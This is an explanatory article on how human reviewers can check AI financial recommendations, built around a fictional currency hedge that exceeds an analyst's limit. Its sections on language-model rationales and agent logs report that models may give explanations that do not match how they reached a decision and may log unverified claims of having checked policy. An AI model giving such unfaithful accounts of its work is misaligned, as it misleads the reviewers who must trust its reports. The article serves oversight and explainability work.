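# Explaining AI financial recommendations to the people who review them

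## What is being reviewed, and what can the reviewer do?

An AI financial recommendation is an AI system's proposal for handling a firm's money, which a person has to decide on. In a manufacturing or trading company, it typically goes to the treasury, the department that holds the firm's cash, makes payments when they are due, and limits the harm from changes in exchange rates and interest rates. A system might propose selling a foreign currency in advance, moving money between accounts, or keeping more cash in hand. An explanation is anything provided with the proposal to help the reviewer judge it, such as the inputs that most affected it, a paragraph of reasons, a range around a forecast, or a list of the limits the system had to stay within.

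Most portfolio decisions in asset management need explicit human approval, so AI agents there work mainly as co-pilots, according to *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026). There is much less agreement about what the human should do at the moment of approval. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for overseeing high-risk systems, notes that people often propose human oversight as a safeguard but typically don't specify what it should consist of. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that simply adding a human to a decision process does not ensure better outcomes. A reviewer needs something definite to check and a definite way to act on what they find, and a worked case makes both easier to see.

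### A hedge and a cash buffer

The firm in this case is fictional and so are all its figures. It is a manufacturer that keeps its books in euros and sells some of its machines to American customers. It expects those customers to pay it in dollars in 90 days. The forecast of the receipts has a 10th percentile of $7m, a median of $10m and a 90th percentile of $12m. An AI system makes two recommendations:

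- sell $9m forward at $1.10 per euro;
- raise the 30-day cash buffer from €4m to €6m.

A treasury analyst reviews both recommendations. The firm's policy lets the analyst hedge at most $8m, so the first recommendation is over the limit regardless of its merits.

A forward contract is an agreement to exchange set amounts of two currencies on a set future date at a rate fixed today. If the firm sells $9m forward at $1.10 per euro, it will hand over $9m in 90 days and receive about €8.18m, whatever the market rate is then. Without the contract, the same dollars would buy €7.5m if the rate were $1.20 and €9m if it were $1.00. The forward is a hedge, which is a position that offsets a risk the firm already carries. It protects the firm from the worse result, but the firm gives up the chance of the better one. If the firm's customers pay only $7m, it still owes the bank $9m and has to buy the missing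 $2m at that day's market rate.

The cash buffer is cash or ready credit that the firm holds in case payments exceed its forecast. Raising it to €6m gives the firm another €2m to draw on if the next 30 days go badly, but ties up €2m that could have repaid debt or earned a return.

### What the three forecast figures mean

A percentile is a value with a stated share of the possible outcomes at or below it. A 10th percentile of $7m means that, under the forecast, there is a one in ten chance that receipts will be $7m or less. The median is the 50th percentile, so receipts are equally likely to fall above or below it. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the ends of a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, here 80 per cent. There is a 10 per cent chance of an outcome below the interval and the same chance of one above it, but the three figures don't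 show how far below $7m receipts could fall in a bad quarter. The interval is also lopsided, extending $3m below the median and only $2m above it.

Draft guidance published in June 2026 by the Financial Stability Board, a global standard setter for finance, includes the range of output among the dimensions on which firms assess an AI model, because the range can indicate how uncertain the output is and whether a single figure represents it well. An analyst who sees only "expected receipts: $10m" cannot tell whether a $9m hedge is cautious or bold.

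Whether to believe the interval depends on how well calibrated the forecaster is. A forecaster is calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so over many quarters about 80 per cent of actual receipts should fall inside the 80 per cent intervals. Over twenty quarters, a calibrated forecaster would average 16 hits, and one whose intervals catch only 70 per cent of outcomes would average 14. Luck alone moves the count by about two in either direction, so five years of records are barely enough to tell the two apart. A forecast also needs more than calibration to be useful. A model that gave $2m to $18m every quarter might be perfectly calibrated and still be no help in choosing the size of a hedge.

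A bad quarter does not by itself make the forecast wrong or the hedge a mistake. If $7m comes in, an event with one chance in ten has happened. The fair test of a recommendation is whether it was sound given what the system and the reviewer could have known on the day.

### From data to proposed action

The $9m figure belongs to the last of four layers: the data, the forecast, the objective and constraints, and the proposed action. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's framework for classifying AI systems (OECD, 2022) draws part of this distinction. It lists forecasting, which uses past behaviour to predict future outcomes, separately from goal-driven optimisation, which seeks the best solution for a given goal or cost function. A system that recommends hedges forecasts first and then optimises, and it can go wrong before, between and after these steps.

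The data are the open invoices, the customers' payment histories, the bank balances, the existing hedges and the market rates. If two subsidiaries have each recorded the same $2m invoice, the forecast will be too high even if every later step is correct. Confusing conventions can also distort the results. At a rate of $1.10 per euro, you divide dollars by 1.10 to get euros. If a data feed recorded the rate as €1.10 per dollar instead, the $9m would appear to be worth €9.9m.

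Good data can still produce a bad forecast. Machine-learning systems find patterns in their training data, and the OECD points out that those patterns can fail in settings that differ meaningfully from that data. If the largest customer has always paid after 60 days but its new owners have decided to pay after 120, the 90-day forecast is wrong even though every invoice in the ledger is correct. The interval may also be too narrow even when the median is right, and no one would notice that error by looking at the $10m.

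The objective is what the system is trying to achieve, and the constraints are the limits it must stay within. In the running case, the one visible fault is that the system proposes $9m when the analyst's limit is $8m. The limit may have been missing from the system's instructions, or the system may have had it and proposed an exception for someone more senior to grant. These call for different responses, but the analyst cannot tell from the figure alone which happened.

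A poorly chosen objective is harder to detect than a missing limit. In the benchmark from *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), language models manage a company's finances, and the prompt sets their primary objective as long-term solvency, through a positive cash position at all times. If the buffer recommendation were based on that objective, €6m would be better than €4m, but €10m would be better still, because the objective attaches no cost to idle cash. A firm that also wanted to limit its interest costs would write a different objective, and could get a different buffer from the same forecast. An analyst who thinks €6m is too much may therefore agree with all of the system's predictions.

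The last item to review is the proposed action, in which the system turns its result into an instruction with an amount, a direction, a date and an instrument. For example, a forward might fall due in 30 days when the receipts it should cover arrive in 90, or an order might buy dollars when it should sell them, which doubles the firm's exposure instead of reducing it. These are mundane mistakes, and an attentive reviewer can catch them without knowing anything about the model.

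The OECD notes that combining models often improves accuracy but also lets errors spread and multiply more easily, especially if the later models do not properly account for the uncertainty in the earlier ones. The hedge could be an example. A crude rule such as "hedge 90 per cent of the median" would produce the same $9m hedge whether the 10th percentile were $3m or $9.5m. Such a rule does not use the interval, but an analyst who saw the interval and the hedge together would naturally assume that the interval had shaped the hedge. Two errors can also cancel out. If a duplicated invoice raises the forecast and an overcautious rule lowers the hedge, the resulting figure can look normal even to an experienced analyst.

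A reviewer who knows which layer a problem is in knows whom to go to. The accounts department can remove a duplicate invoice, whoever maintains the model can look into a stale payment pattern, and only the policy's owners can change a limit. The analyst can often correct a wrong date on the spot.

### Act, escalate, challenge or set aside

Acting means carrying out the recommendation. The analyst compares the €6m buffer with the payments due over the next 30 days, finds the increase reasonable and within their authority, and moves the money.

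Escalating means passing the recommendation to someone with more authority or expertise. For example, the analyst cannot approve the $9m sale, even if they agree with every step of the reasoning, so they escalate it to the treasurer.

A reviewer who challenges a recommendation asks for evidence or a rerun before deciding. For example, the analyst might notice a customer's name twice in the list of invoices and ask for the forecast to be rerun without one of the entries. The recommendation stays open while the analyst waits, and the currency risk remains because the exchange rate can move.

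Setting a recommendation aside means declining to use it. For example, the analyst drops the $9m hedge altogether after a salesperson mentions that the largest American order has fallen through, information the system could not have had. Selling $8m instead, to stay within the limit, also counts as setting the recommendation aside, though it may look milder, because $8m is the analyst's own hedge and needs the analyst's own reasons. A firm that sells nothing forward carries all of its dollar risk, so setting a recommendation aside is not a neutral choice either.

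The analyst can handle the two recommendations separately, for example by raising the buffer and referring the hedge to someone more senior. The choice among the four options depends on authority, evidence and time.

Researchers call accepting a wrong recommendation overreliance. An example is accepting a hedge that rests on the duplicated invoice. Underreliance is rejecting a correct recommendation, as when the analyst distrusts the system and leaves the buffer at €4m, and the firm then runs short despite visible warning signs. Automation bias is the tendency that leads to overreliance. An early draft of the EU's AI Act, quoted in a document on human oversight by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2021), described it as a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, and mentioned systems that give recommendations in particular. The FSB's draft uses "automation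 bias" and "overreliance" as synonyms, but it helps to distinguish them because accepting one wrong recommendation is overreliance but doesn't prove bias. A careful analyst who tested the $9m and missed the duplicate has made the same wrong decision as a colleague who tested nothing, but the two need different remedies.

### How much the system may do alone

How much a reviewer's choice matters depends on what happens if they don't make one. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's securities regulators, issued a toolkit on this and related matters on 25 May 2026, as Regulation Tomorrow reported. The toolkit is non-binding and written for authorities that supervise financial firms, not for a manufacturer's treasury, but its terms apply well enough there too. The table below lists the toolkit's four levels of human involvement, as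 given in a bulletin on Mondaq, and the right-hand column adds the fictional hedge.

| Level | What the system may do | The $9m sale |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-control | It cannot act on its output; the person uses the output or ignores it | The analyst reads the recommendation and places any trade personally |
| Human-in-the-loop | It acts only if a person approves | An order waits on the screen, and the analyst's approval sends it to the bank |
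| Human-on-the-loop | It acts unless a person disapproves | The order goes to the bank at four o'clock unless the analyst blocks it |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | It acts without human involvement | The analyst finds the completed trade in the next morning's records |

The wording is almost the same as in the OECD's framework, which credits a typology from aviation. Systems at the higher levels are not unusual. In slides on the framework, the OECD (2022) classed its example credit-scoring system as human-on-the-loop. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) discusses agents that sweep idle balances, hedge exposures and respond to liquidity triggers around the clock. It notes that these agents bring a gain in speed, but also that a manipulated or misconfigured agent can move real assets quickly.

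Regulators sometimes use similar terms to mean different things. In the FSB's draft, human-in-the-loop means that a human approves all the AI's decisions, much as it does for IOSCO, but human-on-the-loop means that people step in periodically or only where necessary. The FSB's "human-in-command" sets the guardrails for highly autonomous systems. This is nearly the opposite of IOSCO's human-in-control, under which the system cannot act at all. The FSB has since published its final guidance, which asks firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

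The two levels that matter here are human-in-control and human-in-the-loop. At both, the firm's money doesn't move until a person decides, so an explanation can still change that decision. At higher levels of automation, a trade goes ahead unless someone objects, and an explanation mostly helps whoever has to stop the system or deal with the results.

The two lower levels also differ in a way that affects the four outcomes. An analyst who places the trade personally has to enter the amount, direction and date, and can just as easily phone someone with a question first. An approval screen may offer only "approve" and "reject" buttons. The FSB considers oversight meaningful when people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene", and offering only those two choices can deny them sufficient ability. The analyst reviewing the $9m order wants to send it to the treasurer or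 see the forecast again without the duplicate invoice, but the screen has no button for either.

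## What makes an explanation of a recommendation followable?

An explanation is followable if the reviewer can trace, check and contest the steps from the data to the recommended action in the time available. Analysts need such an explanation to decide which button to press, and extra buttons would not help them without it. Many explanations are easy to read but cannot be followed in this sense. For example, "We recommend selling $9m because dollar receipts look strong and the currency outlook is uncertain" is clear, but it contains nothing that the analyst could look up and find to be wrong.

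An explanation is followable to the extent that it is:

- traceable to data;
- cheaper to check than redoing the analysis;
- contrastive, with reasons for this action over the next best one;
- open about uncertainty;
- faithful, so that it reports what in fact produced the output;
- clear about what would reverse the recommendation.

### The case for each test

The analyst can find a fault such as the duplicated invoice only if the explanation leads back to the record that contains it. "The order book is strong" doesn't lead to any record. The analyst can reach the invoice if the explanation links the $9m to the forecast, and the forecast to a list of invoices with customers' names and due dates.

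How long checking takes matters because the analyst has other work. If checking the explanation takes a day, and so would rebuilding the forecast, the analyst either checks it and saves no time or signs without checking. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, and a good explanation takes advantage of this. Predicting which of 200 invoices customers will pay late is hard, but confirming that the three largest invoices exist, fall due on the right dates and appear only once takes a few minutes. If those three make up $6m of the $10m median, the analyst has checked the data behind most of the forecast. The other 197 remain unchecked, so it matters a good deal whether the explanation points to the invoices that most affect the forecast.

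The analyst needs to see what hedging $9m gains over their real alternatives, which are the $8m they could sell on their own authority and perhaps waiting a week. The chance that the dollar will weaken doesn't show this, because it supports selling $5m, $8m or $9m equally well. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles on how people use explanations, lists "why-not" questions separately from "why", "what-if" and "how-to" questions. The analyst should also be able to choose which alternative the recommendation is compared with, because almost any hedge looks sensible next to no hedge at all.

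The range around a forecast is useful only if the explanation connects it to the recommended action. Given only "receipts of $7m to $12m", the analyst has to work out what the low end would mean for a $9m hedge. The explanation's own figures are also uncertain, so an analyst who sees "order book: +$1.1m" should know whether another run would have produced $0.8m.

Faithfulness is the hardest of the six to defend, because if the stated reasons fully justified the $9m and the analyst could check them all, it wouldn't matter whether the system had used them. A mathematical proof is valid even if its author first guessed the result. But the reasons given for a hedge are almost never complete. The analyst can confirm the invoices and the exchange rate but takes the payment pattern and much else on trust, and an invented account of those parts will lead them to check the wrong things. If a duplicated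 invoice produced the $9m and the explanation credits a seasonal upturn, the analyst will look into seasonal demand and may miss the duplicate. Analysts also learn from explanations. One who reads every quarter that the order book drives the hedge will relax when the order book is quiet, which is a mistake if the system has been copying the previous quarter's figure.

The analyst needs to know what would change the recommendation, because news can arrive before the deadline. If they know that the hedge would drop to $8m once expected receipts fell by about $1.1m, they can tell whether a salesperson's doubt about an order should change it. If no plausible change in expected receipts would alter the $9m recommendation, the analyst learns that the system did not base it on the receipts.

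The tests can conflict. A complete record of what the system did would be traceable and faithful but might take two days to read, while a three-line summary takes a minute because it leaves nearly everything out. It helps to put a short explanation on top and link each claim to the detail beneath it. A firm still has to decide how much completeness to give up for speed, and a $9m hedge justifies more reading than a €50,000 transfer between accounts.

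### What existing definitions cover

Regulators and professional bodies have mostly defined explanation for readers other than reviewers. The June draft of the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) defines explainability as the extent to which people can understand how a system gets from inputs to outputs. This includes the factors and logic behind an output, the relative importance of the inputs, and how these relationships change across contexts. The draft treats explainability as a matter of degree and as a characteristic of the model. Whether an explanation is followable depends on the reader and the deadline as well, so the same chart can be followable for the person who built the forecast and useless to the analyst. The FSB addresses readers separately, under transparency, where it advises firms to tailor information to the audience.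 It also notes that a firm can have appropriate information about a model and still not understand how the model turns particular inputs into outputs.

The FSB's definition covers much of what an analyst needs for tracing. It also implies faithfulness, since it concerns how the model actually generates its outputs. It doesn't cover the effort of checking, the next best action or what would reverse the output. The draft also makes a useful distinction between global explanations, which describe how a model behaves overall, and local explanations, which cover one output. The analyst needs a local explanation of the $9m, but a global explanation helps in judging it. If the order book usually adds $0.3m to the forecast and this quarter it adds $1.1m, the difference is reason enough to open the list of invoices.

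*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, found no commonly agreed definition of explainability. It defines the term as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human. The definitions it collected differ mainly in their audience. American regulators ask how an AI approach "uses inputs to produce outputs", the OECD wants the people affected by an outcome to understand it, and Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority asks how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. A treasury analyst has to decide whether to put the firm's money behind the output, usually the same day, whereas a bank's model validator may have weeks and a customer wants to know why the bank refused a loan.

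The investment profession's account comes closer to that situation. *Explainable AI in Finance*, a report by Cheryll-Ann Wilson, stresses human oversight alongside automated tools. The CFA Institute (2025), an association of investment professionals, published the report and in its announcement described explainable AI as techniques for making AI decisions "transparent, auditable, and aligned with human understanding". "Auditable" is close to traceable and checkable. "Aligned with human understanding" is more ambiguous, because an explanation can match what readers expect by leaving out whatever would surprise them.

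According to Funds Europe, the same report points to "evaluative AI", systems that present evidence for and against a decision. For the $9m sale, the evidence in favour would include the €0.68m the forward saves if the euro rises to $1.20. The evidence against would include the €0.82m the firm forgoes if the euro falls to $1.00, and the one-in-ten chance of being at least $2m short of dollars. This layout does well on contrast and uncertainty, but it doesn't show how the system reached $9m, so it could be an excellent briefing without being a faithful explanation.

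### Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs, showing how much each one raised or lowered it. A widely used version relies on Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a forecast, the method runs the model with different sets of inputs, measures how much each input adds when it joins each set, and takes an average. For input i the formula is:

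φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in that set, and v(S) is the model's forecast from only those inputs. The sum runs over every such set. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The bracket with the factorials is a weight equal to the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

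Suppose the receipts forecast uses two inputs, the order book and seasonality. With neither, the model forecasts $8.5m. It forecasts $9.5m with the order book alone, $8.8m with seasonality alone and $10.0m with both. The inputs can be added in two orders, so each order gets a weight of one half. If the order book comes first, it adds $1.0m (from $8.5m to $9.5m). If it comes second, it adds $1.2m (from $8.8m to $10.0m). Its Shapley value is the average, $1.1m. Seasonality adds $0.3m if it comes first and $0.5m if it comes second, so its value is $0.4m. The two values sum to the $1.5m difference between the starting forecast and the final one. Together, the inputs add $0.2m more than the sum of what each adds alone, and the formula splits that extra amount equally between them.

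The analyst now has an explanation of the $10m forecast, but the system recommends selling $9m. It must apply some rule to get from the forecast to the recommendation. The table below compares a rule that hedges 90 per cent of the forecast with the same rule capped at $8m, the analyst's limit.

| Inputs in use | Forecast | Hedge at 90% | Hedge at 90%, capped at $8m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $8.5m | $7.65m | $7.65m |
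| Order book only | $9.5m | $8.55m | $8.00m |
| Seasonality only | $8.8m | $7.92m | $7.92m |
| Both | $10.0m | $9.00m | $8.00m |
| *Shapley value of the order book* | $1.1m | $0.99m | $0.215m |
| *Shapley value of seasonality* | $0.4m | $0.36m | $0.135m |

Changing the system's rule changes the hedge and its attribution, but not the forecast or its attribution. A chart of the forecast's attribution, with $1.1m for the order book and $0.4m for seasonality, therefore cannot show the analyst why the system went over the limit. A firm could instead apply the formula to the hedge itself and count the limit as an input. It could also attribute the 10th percentile separately, since an input can both raise the median and widen the range.

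Even as an account of the forecast, the shares are easy to misread. The order book's share is $1.1m, but losing the order book would lower the forecast by $1.2m, to $8.8m. The share is an average over orderings, so it does not predict what any particular change would do.

Inputs that move together cause a more serious problem. Suppose someone adds a sales report that repeats the order book. The model's forecasts don't change, but the order book and the report now share the credit. The formula gives each of the two about $0.53m and raises seasonality to about $0.43m. An analyst looking at the new chart sees three factors of similar size, though the order information matters as much as it did before. Correlation also makes it unclear what running the model "without" an input means. If orders always peak in December, software that fills in an average order book but leaves the month as December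 gives the model a situation that has never occurred.

The number of sets is also a problem, because it doubles with every input. Twenty inputs give just over a million sets, so unless the model's form allows a shortcut, the software works from a sample, and two runs can produce different shares. LIME, a related method, makes many small changes to the inputs, records how the output moves, and fits a simple formula to the results near the case being explained. Its explanation can also depend on which changes the software tries. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (Cheng, Wang and Ghose, 2026) cites earlier work which found that attributions can be brittle under small disturbances and open to deliberate manipulation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also list instability and inaccuracy among the limits of existing techniques in general.

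### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the recommendation. Software finds it by searching for the inputs closest to the actual ones that lead to a different output. In symbols, if x is the actual inputs and h is the system's hedge, the software looks for the x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′) while keeping h(x′) at or below the $8m limit. If the system hedges 90 per cent of the median forecast, the highest median that meets the limit is $8m divided by 0.9, or about $8.9m. The explanation would then read: "With median receipts of $8.9m or less, the hedge would have been within your limit."

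This is more useful to the analyst than the attribution. It concerns the hedge, compares it with an amount the analyst could approve, and gives the analyst something to look for: any doubtful receipt worth $1.1m or more, such as a duplicated $2m invoice. If the forecast counts both invoice entries in full, removing one lowers the median to $8m and the hedge to $7.2m.

Whether a counterfactual is feasible depends on who is reading it. A loan applicant needs a change they can make, so "be ten years younger" doesn't help them. An analyst needs a change that might already be true or might become true. "If the largest customer paid after 120 days" is feasible in this sense, even though the analyst has no influence over the customer. "If the order book were empty and seasonal sales were at their peak" is not, because the two don't occur together. A search that changes one input and holds the rest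 fixed will easily produce such combinations.

Developers also have to choose how to measure the "smallest" change. They must decide, for example, whether a ten-day delay is a larger or smaller change than a cancelled $1m order. Different scales produce different counterfactuals, each correct for its scale, and an analyst who sees only one may suppose that nothing else would have changed the result. Letting analysts propose the change themselves avoids much of this problem. They could enter a late payment, for instance, and see the new hedge. Most explanations are still static, as Zhang and colleagues report, though simulation is among the most common features of the interactive ones.

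The system needs to actually run the changed case, because a language model can write a convincing sentence about what would have happened without anyone having tried it. Cheng and colleagues describe one line of research that does this by asking a language model to write altered inputs and then examining how the predictions change. Even then, the counterfactual shows only what the system would have done. It will accurately describe how the 90 per cent rule behaves, though the rule itself may be a poor one.

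### Decision trees and optimisers

Some systems have a mechanism simple enough to serve as the explanation. A decision tree, for example, reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions. For the hedge, a tree-based model might recommend hedging 90 per cent of the median because the 10th percentile of receipts is above $6m and the payment date is less than 120 days away. The analyst can check each condition in a minute and can see what would reverse the result, because the thresholds are visible.

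The path through a decision tree is a faithful explanation only if the tree made the recommendation. Developers often train a simple tree to imitate a more complicated model and present the tree's path as the reason. Even if the tree matches the model in 95 per cent of cases, the other 5 per cent may include the unusual quarters in which review matters most. A model that combines several hundred trees also has no single path to show. Even when a single tree did make the recommendation, its path can mislead. A small change in the training data can produce different questions, especially where two inputs move together and either could have been used. Thresholds also give the impression that circumstances change sharply at the cut-off. With a cut-off at $6m, a forecast of $5.99m may produce a quite different hedge from one of $6.01m, although nobody in the treasury would think a $20,000 difference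 justified the change.

The explanation of an optimiser's recommendation can be a list of the constraints that bind. A constraint binds if it stops the optimiser from choosing an action that scores better on its objective. Suppose the optimiser minimises a penalty of €2,000 × (h − 9)², where h is the hedge in millions of dollars. In this much simplified objective, $9m is the best balance between hedging too little and too much. With no limit on the hedge, the optimiser chooses $9m and the penalty is zero. With a limit of $8m, it chooses $8m, the limit binds, and the penalty is €2,000.

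The list of binding constraints shows whether the optimiser treated the $8m limit as fixed, which the attribution left unclear. An optimiser with that limit as a fixed constraint could not have returned $9m. If the limit isn't on the list, the analyst can ask whether anyone entered it, or whether the system treats it as a preference that it can override for a penalty. An optimiser can also calculate what the alternatives would cost. Under this objective, an $8.5m hedge costs only €500 more than a $9m one, and no hedge at all costs €162,000 more. Knowing this, the analyst may reasonably decide that the difference between $8m and $9m is not worth the treasurer's time.

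Optimisers often also report a shadow price, the rate at which the result would improve if a constraint were relaxed slightly. Here it is €4,000 for each extra $1m. Raising the limit by $0.1m saves €380, close to the €400 calculated from the shadow price, but raising it by $1m saves only €2,000 because each further increase saves less. If several constraints bind at the same point, there may be more than one valid set of shadow prices, and the software will typically report just one. The larger weakness is that an optimiser doesn't check its forecast. Its explanation of how it got from $10m to $9m can be exact and faithful even if the $10m forecast is wrong.

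### Rationales written by language models

A language model can put all of this into ordinary prose, which most reviewers find easiest to read. The prose can include the invoices, the comparison of $9m with $8m and what would change the result. But the way a language model writes doesn't guarantee that the prose matches the computation. It produces text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. If it writes its reasons after its answer, they cannot have produced the answer. Even if it writes them first, so that they can influence the answer, the answer may still depend on something the reasons leave out.

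The FSB's draft gives the example of an insurer that uses a language model to help process claims. The insurer turns on a feature that makes the model set out its steps, but does not treat those steps as proof, because recent research shows that a model may describe one set of steps while using another. It therefore limits the system to some of its claims staff, requires qualified people to review the output, and tests whether the results stay stable. Cheng and colleagues make the same point about written reasoning in business decisions, citing 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues on convincing explanations that do not match a model's actual decision process.

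Cheng and colleagues tried to close the gap by training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on a public American dataset of mortgage applications. The model wrote its reasoning, then an explanation, then its decision to approve or deny, and a correct decision earned a reward that applied to all three. With the prompt for experts, the trained model scored 0.897 on a scale from 0 to 1 that balances false positives against missed cases, compared with 0.723 for the untrained version and 0.730 for GPT-5. Loan professionals also rated its explanations above the untrained model's for relevance to risk, fit with the decision and how well they explained it.

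These results are good evidence that training can make explanations more useful to read, but much weaker evidence that it makes them faithful. Writing the explanation first allows it to shape the decision but doesn't ensure that it will. The reward depended on getting the decision right, so a correct decision would have received the same reward whether or not the model used the explanation. The professionals could judge whether an explanation suited a case, but they couldn't tell from the text whether it had caused the decision. The study was also about mortgages, so it doesn't show how often a model's explanation of a hedge would be unfaithful.

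Cheng and colleagues warn that asking a model to speak as an underwriter in one prompt and to write to the applicant in another can change the decision as well as the wording. They addressed this by training the tone separately from the decision rule. If a treasury asks a model for a detailed explanation for the analyst and a short one for the treasurer, the analyst and treasurer might likewise end up discussing different recommendations without noticing.

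A reviewer can test a rationale by changing the inputs and rerunning the system. Suppose the rationale attributes the $9m recommendation to a strong order book. The analyst, or whoever maintains the system, halves the order book and runs it again. If the answer is still $9m, the order book was not the reason, or not a sufficient one. They then change an input the rationale doesn't mention, such as last quarter's hedge. If changing that figure from $9m to $6m lowers the new recommendation to $6m, the system has been anchoring on the old number, and the rationale did not describe how it reached its recommendation. Each version needs several runs because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Passing these tests doesn't establish that a rationale is faithful, since the real driver may be something that nobody thought to change.

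Firms often have little else to go on. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, observes that the most powerful models are in many respects the least explainable, particularly when a bank builds on another company's proprietary model. A treasury that buys its system from a vendor is in much the same position.

### Logs of an agent's steps

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, calling other software along the way. The programs around it can record the time, request and result of each call. For the hedge, a log might show that the agent retrieved 200 open invoices, ran the receipts forecast, fetched an exchange rate of $1.10 and drafted an order for $9m. The FSB suggests that explaining an agent's output means tracing its reasoning steps, tool use and intermediate decisions, because the final output alone may not reveal an error made along the way.

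Logs are the strongest of these methods for tracing, and sometimes the most informative thing about a log is a missing step. If the agent never opened the treasury policy, for example, that probably explains why it proposed more than the $8m limit. But a record that the agent opened the policy doesn't prove that it used it, since it may have found the limit and lost track of it forty steps later.

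Many logs also mix records made by ordinary software with statements written by the language model. "Forecast service returned $10.0m at 08:05" is a software record, and it is as reliable as the software that made it. "Checked the exposure and found it consistent with policy" may be the model's own account of what it did, which needs the same suspicion as any other written rationale. Showing both in the same typeface may lead the analyst to trust them equally. It would be safer to mark which entries come from the model and to link every recorded call to the data it returned.

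A reviewer with half an hour also cannot work through a log of 600 lines. A summary helps, but if a language model writes it, the summary may not be faithful to the log. A log also covers only one run, and an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when it gains new tools or prompts, according to the FSB's final guidance as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). CNA reported that the guidance advises firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans", replacing an earlier suggestion that they treat AI systems as "synthetic employees". An analyst who read last quarter's log closely and found it in order should not assume that the agent took the same route this time.

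### Combining the methods

No single method passes all six tests on the $9m hedge.

| Method | Traceable | Cheap to check | Contrastive | Open about uncertainty | Faithful | Shows what would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution of the forecast | To inputs, not to invoices | No, it takes reruns | Only with a baseline forecast | No | Roughly, for the forecast | No |
| Counterfactual | To the inputs it changes | Yes, one rerun | Yes, with $8m | No | If someone ran it on the real system | Yes |
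| Decision-tree path | To input values | Yes | With neighbouring branches | Rarely | If the tree is the model | Yes |
| Binding constraints | To limits, not to invoices | Yes | Yes, with a price | If the objective uses the range | From forecast to hedge | For changes in the limits |
| Written rationale | If it links to records | If it links to records | Often | In words | Unknown | Only as a claim |
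| Agent log | Yes | Not if it is long | No | No | For recorded calls only | No |

The FSB advises firms against relying too heavily on one method and suggests combining two or more where appropriate. For this hedge, a reasonable one-page explanation would show the invoices behind the forecast, the cost of choosing $8m instead, and the level of receipts at which the recommendation changes. Agreement between methods is reassuring about the explanation, but it is not evidence that the hedge is right. The attribution, the counterfactual and the optimiser all use a forecast that counts one invoice twice, so they can agree even though the forecast is $2m too high. Of the three items on the page, only the list of invoices would let a reviewer find the error.

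Requiring all this may rule out the model that predicts best, because it may be one that nobody can explain well. Both the FSB and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues accept that a firm may sometimes prefer such a model if it has adequate safeguards. A treasury, for example, might use an opaque forecast with a good record of calibration, provided that reviewers can inspect the steps from forecast to hedge. Where explanation falls short, the FSB's draft recommends compensating controls, such as tighter limits on use, a second model for comparison, stress tests and closer human oversight. The final text keeps the advice to choose more explainable systems where feasible or to consider such controls, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026).

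Closer human oversight is an odd remedy for a poor explanation, though, because the reviewer is the one who needed the explanation. A second reviewer given the same unhelpful paragraph adds little beyond a signature. A second model, or a simple spreadsheet that hedges a fixed share of the invoiced dollars, at least gives the analyst another number to compare with the $9m. If the controls cannot reduce the risk enough, the FSB's draft advises firms to consider a more explainable system, or one without AI, even if it performs less well.

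## When should a reviewer act, escalate, challenge or set aside?

By the time the analyst has followed the explanation as far as the deadline allows, what they have found usually settles the outcome. They can work through four questions, in this order:

1. Does the recommendation rest on something the analyst knows to be false, with no time to repair it? If so, set it aside.
2. Is there a doubtful input or step that somebody could check? If so, challenge it, provided the check is worth its cost.
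3. Does it breach a limit, or depend on a judgement beyond the analyst's authority or expertise? If so, escalate it.
4. If none of these applies, act.

Challenging before escalating can save work. Suppose the $9m hedge is over the analyst's $8m limit and a customer's name also appears twice among the invoices. If the analyst escalates straight away, the treasurer has to consider an exception to the limit based on a forecast that may be $2m too high. If the analyst challenges first and the accounts department confirms the duplicate, the corrected hedge is $7.2m and nobody needs an exception. When time is short, the analyst can do both at once, as long as the treasurer hears about the possible duplicate.

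### The $9m hedge, one fact at a time

In an easier version of the case, the analyst's limit is $10m, the invoices are in order and the forward falls due when the receipts do. Each row below changes only one fact.

| What changes | Outcome | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Act | Every step holds and the amount is within the limit |
| The limit is $8m | Escalate | The analyst cannot approve the last $1m |
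| A customer's name appears twice in the invoices | Challenge | Accounts can find out whether there are two invoices or one |
| The system proposes a currency option, which the analyst has never priced | Escalate | The amount is within the limit but the judgement is beyond the analyst |
| The largest order has fallen through, and a rerun takes ten minutes | Challenge | The premise is false but easy to repair |
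| The largest order has fallen through, and the forecast runs only overnight | Set aside | The premise is false and the deadline is today |
| The analyst has a hunch that the dollar will rise | Act | No check would settle it |

The firm hedges because nobody knows where the dollar is going, so a hunch about it is not enough reason to challenge the recommendation in the last row. The analyst has grounds for a challenge once they can tie the hunch to something they can check, such as a two-day-old exchange rate in the data.

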